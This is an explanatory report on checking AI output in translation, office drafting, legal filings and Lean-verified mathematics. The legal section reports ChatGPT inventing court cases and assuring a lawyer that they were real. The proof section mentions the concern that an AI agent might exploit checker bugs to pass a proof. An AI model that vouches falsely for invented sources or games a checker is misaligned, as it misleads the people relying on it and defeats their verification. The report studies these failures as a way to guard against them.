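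### When software does the scoring

Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers often have software score translations instead. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used texts and human scores from 2025 to test whether scoring programs could pick the best of eight translations of the same text. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time, and the older programs did little better. Language models that compared the translations in pairs were more accurate. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the best Chinese translation in about 20% of cases and the best Russian one in about 36%. Both models were wrong more often than right, although the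 eight candidates included some of the year's strongest systems and may have differed only slightly.

Automatic scoring can also miss gross errors. Kanojia and colleagues used scoring programs to choose among 26 translations of each document, and found that 54 of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh were in the wrong language. Nearly all of these were in fluent Russian, which the programs had ranked above correct Kazakh.

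An AI judge may rank human translations too low. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports one such judge's ranking of the WMT26 entries, made before the human scores were available. Corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, while translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge may have rated polished work above first drafts, or penalised translators for departing from the structure of the original. The human scores support the second explanation, since annotators ranked the translations written from scratch first.

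Most figures for the newest models come from AI judges and share these weaknesses. In *Hy-MT3*, two AI judges scored translations of most of the WMT26 texts in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both averaged about 89 out of 100, and Microsoft Translator about 67. The 22-point gap is probably real, and it matters to anyone who uses the translation tool built into their software. The ranking of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is much less certain.

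### Sentences chosen because models fail on them

Good systems now make few obvious mistakes on ordinary test texts. *North Small Translate* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, calls an older WMT collection mostly "solved". To find out what remains difficult, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from 3,456 examples in 109 languages, which 307 contributors supplied between May and September 2026.

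Each contributor entered a text and a correct translation. The website then showed translations of the text by up to ten systems. The contributor looked for mistakes that several systems shared and wrote one or more rules that a correct translation must satisfy. A language model checked every translation against every rule. An example qualified only if the contributor's own translation passed and all but two of the ten systems failed. Another contributor who knew both languages then checked that the example was fair and the mistake significant.

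One example asks for a Czech translation of this sentence:

*The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record.*

The nurses in this example hold a men's record, so they must be men. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural, *sestry*, which made the nurses women. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. The rule for this example rejects *sestra* and similar words.

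Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 of the hardest text examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and passed about 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 32% and Google Translate about 2%. The human translations passed at least 99% of the time according to four of the six models used as checkers, and 90% or 91% according to the other two.

Gemini's 58% failure rate comes from a collection that contains only texts on which most systems failed, so it does not apply to translation in general. If at most two of ten systems may pass an example, their average pass rate cannot exceed 20%, however well they translate ordinary sentences. The human rate is high because contributors could submit an example only if their own translation passed. The percentages are useful for comparing models on difficult sentences and for tracking progress, but they do not measure how often such sentences occur. Contributors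 made ten attempts, on average, before they had a valid example, which suggests that failures were fairly hard to find.

Tencent's tests are closer to everyday use. AI judges checked translations of 5,000 real-world texts by its earlier model, Hy-MT2. They found at least one accuracy problem, slight or serious, in 56% of the translations, and omissions or additions in 21%. The newer model in *Hy-MT3* reduced the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%. Hy-MT2 is fairly small and scored about 16 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the WMT26 texts, so people who use the leading models should see fewer errors.

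### Failing to notice the difficulty

When Zouhar and colleagues showed models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Since the models could usually translate correctly with the rules, most of their failures without them came from not detecting the difficulty in the sentence, rather than from a lack of vocabulary or grammar.

Asking models to look for difficulties first helped only a little. When they wrote their own rules before translating, the pass rate rose to 13.0%. To write a useful rule about the nurses, a model must already have worked out that they are men and that the usual Czech word would be wrong.

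But some of the rules gave the model the answer, such as one specifying that *babka* should mean a pastry. Others, such as a demand for a creative pun, left the model to find most of the solution itself. The 89.8% average includes both kinds, so it probably overstates what a simple warning would achieve.

A user can apply the same idea by adding context to the request. Writing "both nurses are men", for example, removes the difficulty. But the user has to foresee it, and an English speaker who knows no Czech has little reason to suspect that "nurse" will be hard to translate.

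Asking a second AI system to check the translation is less promising. Zouhar and colleagues had six models rate the translations without showing these judges the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed about two thirds of the examples, but the judges gave its translations average scores between 76 and 90 out of 100. In the judges' instructions, such scores mean a good translation that needs light proofreading. Five of the six judges rated GPT-5.6 Sol's translations above the human ones. Most of the judges also favoured their own translations over those of other models, but this bias was much smaller when they were given the rules.

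People who knew both languages also gave the models fairly good marks at first. Twenty-two annotators rated translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0. After reading the rules, they gave averages of 90.8 and 68.1, so the gap grew from about 4 points to about 23. The annotators may have overlooked the errors the first time or, as the researchers suggest, noticed them but thought them less important than the contributor did. The rules may also have influenced their ratings, since a reader who has just learned of a flaw is likely to mark it down.

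### Readers who know only one of the languages

A person who knows only the original language can explain to the model what they mean, but cannot read the translation. Many such people have the translation translated back, which can reveal a missing paragraph or a wrong number. It would probably not reveal the mistake about the nurses, because *sestry* would come back into English as "nurses", as in the original. Translating back hides any error in a distinction that the original language does not make, such as the gender of a noun or, for English, the choice between a formal and a familiar "you". It can also introduce new errors, which may lead the user to reject a good translation.

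Someone who knows only the language of the translation can tell when a sentence is clumsy or contradicts another, but not when a smooth sentence has the wrong meaning or a warning about a drug is missing.

A single untranslated word can make a medical instruction dangerous. The English word "once" is also the Spanish word for eleven. If a pharmacy label is in Spanish except for that word, a patient who should take a tablet once a day could think the dose is eleven. A bilingual reader would catch the error immediately, but a pharmacist who speaks only English and a patient who speaks only Spanish might both miss it. The WMT26 scores are a poor guide to how often such errors occur, because the texts come mainly from speech, social media, news and software. An average score also gives no extra weight to a word that determines a dose.

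US law requires human review of some medical translations. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The rule allows hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money to use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender identity provisions, but its decision did not concern the translation requirement.

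The requirement puts someone who can read both texts between the machine and the patient, and even a careful patient cannot replace that person. According to Kanojia and colleagues, machine translations corrected by humans at WMT26 contained an average of 0.36 major errors per passage, compared with 0.30 in translations written from scratch and 0.55 in the team's own entry, which no human had corrected. The comparison is rough because the three figures come from partly different passages, but it suggests that human correction brings a machine translation close to human quality without removing every serious error. The translators in the competition also did not face the time pressure of a patient waiting to go home.

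The annotators' second set of ratings suggests that reviewers would probably catch more errors if they knew where to look. A doctor who knows that a patient takes two drugs with similar names could tell the translator, just as a user can tell a model.

The rule also depends on staff recognising which texts need review. Consent forms and lists of doses obviously do, but a short message to a patient may not seem complex or technical to the English speaker who wrote it. The sentence about the two nurses doesn't seem complex or technical either.

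## Drafting office documents and court filings

People who ask a model for a draft can usually read the result, unlike those who ask for a translation into a language they don't know, and they often know the subject. They can therefore check the draft before sending it, and the recipient will probably assume they have.

### Models' drafts compared with experts' work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the product the professional made in response, such as a report or slide deck. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

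For 220 of the tasks, other people in the expert's occupation compared unlabelled versions by the models and the expert, and explained which they preferred. In the first results, from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The best of the later models won or tied in roughly 74% of comparisons with experts.

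The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks the newest models in *All evaluations*, which includes a version of the test called GDPval-AA. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo scores, which rate competitors by their results against one another, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of direct comparisons, so the three models are nearly level. The scores do not measure how any of them compares with an expert.

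The grading was less blind than intended. For example, Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some wins and losses probably reflected graders' personal preferences.

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons for rejecting the work of four models. The most common reason for rejecting work by Claude, Gemini and Grok was that it did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files or ignored the data provided. GPT-5's work was rejected mainly for its formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Someone sending out the work would notice a missing file or a black square, but could easily overlook an invented figure in a tidy table.

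GPT-5's black squares disappeared when it was given detailed instructions to inspect its own files. Together with other changes, the instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. Peters and Chin-Yee had tested a general request for accuracy on summaries, but it mostly backfired. GPT-5's instructions may have worked better because they named particular things to check, such as whether any text ran off the page.

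Additional experts then rated how bad GPT-5's losing drafts were. They judged about half of them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and preferred another 23% to the human version, contradicting the first verdict. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic, a category for work that might insult a customer, recommend fraud or give a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so fewer than 2% of all its drafts were catastrophic. At that rate, someone who delegated one such task every working day could receive about four catastrophic drafts a year. The win rate doesn't reflect how serious these failures are, because a catastrophic draft and a report with an ugly chart each count as one loss.

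### The time it takes to review a draft

An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks, while GPT-5 took between four and five. But graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. Suppose that an expert asks the model once, reviews the draft, and does the whole task personally if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)·H

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, w the chance that the draft is good enough, and H the time the expert needs to do the task. For GPT-5, T is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which saves 11%. With GPT-4o, which rarely produced a good enough draft, the expert would have finished sooner by ignoring the model. If w rose to 74% and nothing else changed, T would fall to about 219 minutes, and half of that would be review.

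The formula overstates the time lost to a losing draft, because an expert could often repair it instead of starting again. But it also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. It also shows why skipping the review is tempting, since a person who does so finishes in under five minutes.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Its requests give the model the background it needs, and experts rated 89% of them as well specified. None of the tasks depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software, or knowing things that nobody has written down. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length by omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. A manager who asks for "a note on the supplier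 problem" leaves the model to work out which problem is meant and who will read the note.

The models' win rates were also highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. As with summaries, the models were weakest on the work people have most reason to delegate. OpenAI was testing its own products, but this is less of a concern because a competitor's model came first.

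### The consultants experiment

In the best-known experiment on professional work with AI, run in 2023 when GPT-4 was new, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

One group of tasks, in 18 parts, involved developing and launching a new product. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, were 25.1% faster, and produced work of 40% higher quality.

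The researchers designed another task to mislead GPT-4. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview material to reach the right conclusion. Without AI, 84.5% of them answered correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average drop of about 19 percentage points. As with the students in the flight simulator, the aid led many consultants to do worse on a task they could have managed without it.

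The study came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). By then several generations of models had replaced GPT-4. About two thirds of GDPval's tasks require the model to use attached files, sometimes dozens of them, so they resemble the task GPT-4 failed. The best models now match or beat an expert on most of these tasks. The 19-point drop is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a current model, which might well solve the same case.

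Models can now do more than they could, but users still get no warning when they give a model a task it can't do. The consultants' behaviour may have changed less than the models have. If anything, a user whose model fails once in fifty tasks has had less practice at recognising failures than the consultants had.

### Who pays for a poor draft

When the sender skips the review, the first careful reader has to do it. The 109 minutes GDPval's graders spent reviewing, worth about $86 at median wages, give a rough idea of the cost. A recipient may need longer, because they have not seen the request or the source files and may not know that a model wrote the draft. The lost time also grows with the number of readers. If a sender saves an hour by not checking a report, and ten colleagues each lose ten minutes to a wrong figure in it, their employer loses 40 minutes overall.

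Offices seldom record the time colleagues spend dealing with a bad memo, but lawyers bill for theirs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that filings with AI-generated errors waste the time and money of the court and the other side. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations in his filings.

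Most such payments are smaller. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found a median of $3,000 among 158 American cases in which a lawyer was involved and the court set a sum. The largest was $110,204.38. These figures mix fines with compensation for the other side's fees, so they only loosely measure the time recipients lost.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions, records the sequence of events.

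A passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT to find cases that supported their side. They filed a brief citing at least six invented decisions, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written these copies too, and they cited other cases that did not exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision.

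One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. According to ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem*, it answered that they were and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. A search in either would have shown that the cases were fake. Reading the decisions closely might have shown this too, since Castel attached one to his order and called its legal analysis gibberish.

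Castel punished the lawyers mainly for what they did after the challenge, and later courts have followed the same reasoning. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, for example, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit imposed penalties of $2,500 each and a six-month suspension in June 2026. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the brief. The Board of Immigration Appeals barred the suspended lawyer from the immigration courts for the same six months in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026). He disputed that he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit.

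Some lawyers have been suspended for longer, but rarely because of AI alone. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases. She had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

### Counting the errors that courts notice

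Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began his database in April 2025. It held 1,455 decisions in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far, or about 200 for the full quarter if the pace held.

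Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it. Decisions come some time after the filings, and he adds older decisions as he finds them, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, and judges may be less inclined to write about an error that has become routine.

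Tests of the models themselves show less steady progress. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that early versions of GPT-4o invented far fewer legal citations than GPT-3.5, but that the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from November 2025. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations would contain about one invented case on average. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The tests did not cover models from late 2026, so they can't confirm or contradict Charlotin's explanation for this year's decline.

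When Vaquill downloaded the database in October, 885 of its 1,492 American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. But entries involving lawyers had risen from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts usually did not establish which tool the lawyer had used. Of the 117 entries that name one, about half mention ChatGPT and 30 to 40 mention products made for lawyers.

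These counts can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings have been checked. The database contains only errors that someone caught and a court then wrote about. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared an earlier count of about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, and calculated a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody used AI, so the calculated rate is of little use for estimating the risk to someone who does.

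A count of caught errors can rise while the number of errors falls. Suppose 10,000 filings a year contain an invented case and opponents catch 5% of them, which adds 500 entries to the database. If the number of bad filings halves but opponents catch 15%, the database gains 750 entries, and the problem appears to have grown by half. Charlotin's view that there are not many cases, "all things considered", is likewise an impression of the number that courts have caught.

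To estimate a rate, researchers have to check a known total. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were invented, a figure it describes as conservative. The 111 million references cover more than one year, so the rate for 2025 must be above 0.13%. Journals and the sites that host unpublished papers caught only a fraction of the invented references. Their reviewers are experts in the subject, but unlike opposing lawyers in a court case, they gain little by looking up every reference.

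### The Deloitte report

Unlike a court filing, a consultant's report has no opposing lawyer to read it. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. In August a welfare academic noticed several errors in it and contacted a journalist, whose questions appear in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released.

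The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the Australian constitution. The report also misspelled a judge's name and attributed a quote from the judge to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The journalist pointed out in a further query that the case number given for the order belonged to an unrelated migration case (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

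Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code. Just before finishing the report, Deloitte's team also used AI for two tasks it called "publishing related": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations to follow a style guide. For these it used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own MyAssist, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

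Shortening a summary takes judgement, and a model asked to complete a citation can fill any gap with a plausible but wrong title as easily as with the right one. Both tasks may have seemed safe because they sound clerical.

The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of the original contract. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. This may well be true, since much of the work concerned an IT system, but the department's officials had to trust Deloitte's word. They had written to Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis.

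### Why nobody looked the sources up

The department checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, almost all broken links and missing or misplaced page numbers. A citation to an invented book passes that kind of check because it lists an author, publisher, year and page numbers, and has no link to break. The official was looking for mistakes that a tired human writer makes, such as a stray space in a web address, and human writers seldom make up a book and attribute it to a real professor.

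Deloitte's report had at least 138 footnotes. At five minutes each, checking them all would have taken more than eleven hours, but the department had set aside one day that week for feedback. Most of the references were real, so anyone who looked up the first few would have had little reason to continue. After the scandal, department staff did work that the department had paid Deloitte to do. They went through the references one by one, marked each as accurate or in need of review, and wrote "unable to find" beside several.

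Deloitte had also trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources. In the September letter, it wrote that a review had corrected some of the errors in the output but not all. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the review was not the one that Deloitte's policies required.

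Dividing up the work can make checking worse, because each person may believe that someone else is doing it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI committee and had taken several courses on AI. He used an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise, to help draft and condense his arguments. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without looking at the sources himself. His firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Because of these precautions, the judge did not penalize the firm, but he ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The lawyer may have relied on his colleagues much as the students in the flight simulator relied on their aid.

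Some professionals may delegate work to AI without intending to. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case in the High Court, and that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report, which is quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A lawyer who distrusts chatbots may still trust a search engine, and may not notice that part of the results page is a model's answer rather than a list of sources.

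### Real sources that do not support the claim

Confirming that a source exists is only the first of several checks.

| Question | How to check | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for its title or case number | The two books in the Deloitte report |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the full text | The judge's words in the Deloitte report |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage and what surrounds it | The cases in *Leiske v. Kidd* |

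The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* cited real cases, but it included quotations that appear in none of them and misstated the law in them. The day after the other side complained, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the lawyers made a similar correction, deleting the invented cases but keeping the statements of law that depended on them. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup.

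Deloitte's report may contain a subtler example. It cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support designing software in modules. According to the journalist, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. If so, correcting the title would direct readers to a real article in the right journal, but the article still wouldn't support the report's claim.

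Even an exact quotation can mislead. Suppose that a judge writes:

*The tenant argues that a landlord must repair a roof within seven days.*

A judge may describe a party's argument that "a landlord must repair a roof within seven days" and then reject it. A brief that quotes only those words cites a real case and quotes it accurately, but it presents a rule that the court refused to accept. Someone who searches the decision for the quotation will find it and may not read far enough to see the rejection.

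These errors will probably make up a growing share of the total, because software can now catch many invented cases by checking citations against a database. They appeared as early as *Mata v. Avianca*, for which Charlotin lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten invented ones. Research tools made for lawyers look up real decisions before they answer, which should prevent most invented cases. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The versions they tested are now old, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors in a brief whose author had used Westlaw's AI assistant, CoCounsel.

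A model can help with the last check if it receives the source and one narrow question in a new session, as in Zyskind's tests. But the models in those tests still accepted some wrong claims, and a lawyer can't tell which ones without reading the cases.

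## Mathematical proofs and computer programs

Difficulty alone does not separate the tasks that language models do reliably from the ones they don't. Earlier chatbots wrote fluent letters but got school arithmetic wrong, and many people still expect models to be reliable at routine writing and unreliable at hard reasoning. In August 2026, however, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Yet in Zyskind's tests the released model, GPT-6 Astra, seldom said plainly that nobody had studied a question, which is a much easier task.

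A model can also solve some hard problems without being reliable at them. In October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly nine in ten led to no published result.

Such a success rate is useful only if someone can tell the successes from the failures. Suppose a model finds correct proofs for 10 of 100 problems and writes plausible but wrong proofs for the other 90. A perfect check passes only the 10 correct proofs. A check that misses one in ten wrong proofs also passes 9 wrong ones, so almost half of the proofs that pass are wrong.

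### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. Published proofs skip many steps that an expert can fill in, and some of those steps turn out to be false. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people leave it to a computer. The program mathematicians use most is Lean, which dates from 2013.

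A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems already proved. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

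Lean's one official way to leave a gap is to write "sorry" in place of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that Lean will then provisionally treat the statement as proved, whatever it is. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to confirm that it contains no "sorry".

If the kernel works correctly, the conclusion of any proof it accepts is guaranteed to follow from the stated definitions and axioms. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, so it doesn't matter that a language model wrote it. No check on summaries, translations or legal briefs provides a comparable guarantee.

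The kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, which led to a short spike of reported bugs in Lean and other proof checkers. People usually protect against such bugs by running the same proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 for Lean. Breitner created one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Some people had worried that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to.

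Until recently, formal proofs required too much work for most research. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model check their own papers.

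Checking a proof can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to run it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

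### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right at first glance:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written. A model asked to settle it could disprove it in a line or two, and someone who saw only the theorem's name might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

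A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. What the theorem states depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistaken definition would usually make the theorem false. That is reasonable, but some mistaken definitions make a theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the resulting proof too.

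The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no such problem. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. He published it as Lean code instead of a traditional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The code has 17.4 million lines. But people had reviewed Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed (Novaknown, 2026, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. A person could therefore check what the code proves by reading a tiny part of it.

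Every independent checker accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said that no one, including him, understood it, but that he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had seen.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a much shorter proof, which settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving its points. When a globe spins, for example, nearly every point on it moves, but the line through the poles stays where it is. An internal Claude model constructed an operator for which no such subspace exists, so the answer is no. Antipov (2026) reports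 in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the proof is five pages long.

In the 1980s, mathematicians had found counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles may not be defined. A formal proof about Banach spaces would therefore have established only what was already known. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced each term back to its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors ran three proof checkers, and all three accepted the proof. They also removed "closed" from the condition on subspaces, which makes the claim false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. The result contradicts two 2023 papers that claimed to prove the opposite, one of them by Per Enflo, who had constructed one of the earlier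 counterexamples.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

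The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus, invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker would have caught the error, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before.

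The three withdrawals are less than 1% of the about 400 papers that had no Lean code. That is a lower bound on the share with serious errors because, like Charlotin's database of court decisions, it includes only errors that someone has found, and experts need a long time to read hundreds of papers from many different fields.

Lean code can also make a paper look more reliable than it is. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 results with code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees the code beside the paper could easily assume that it covers the main result. Like the real cases cited in *Leiske v. Kidd*, correct code may not support the author's claim.

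### Correct proofs and useful ones

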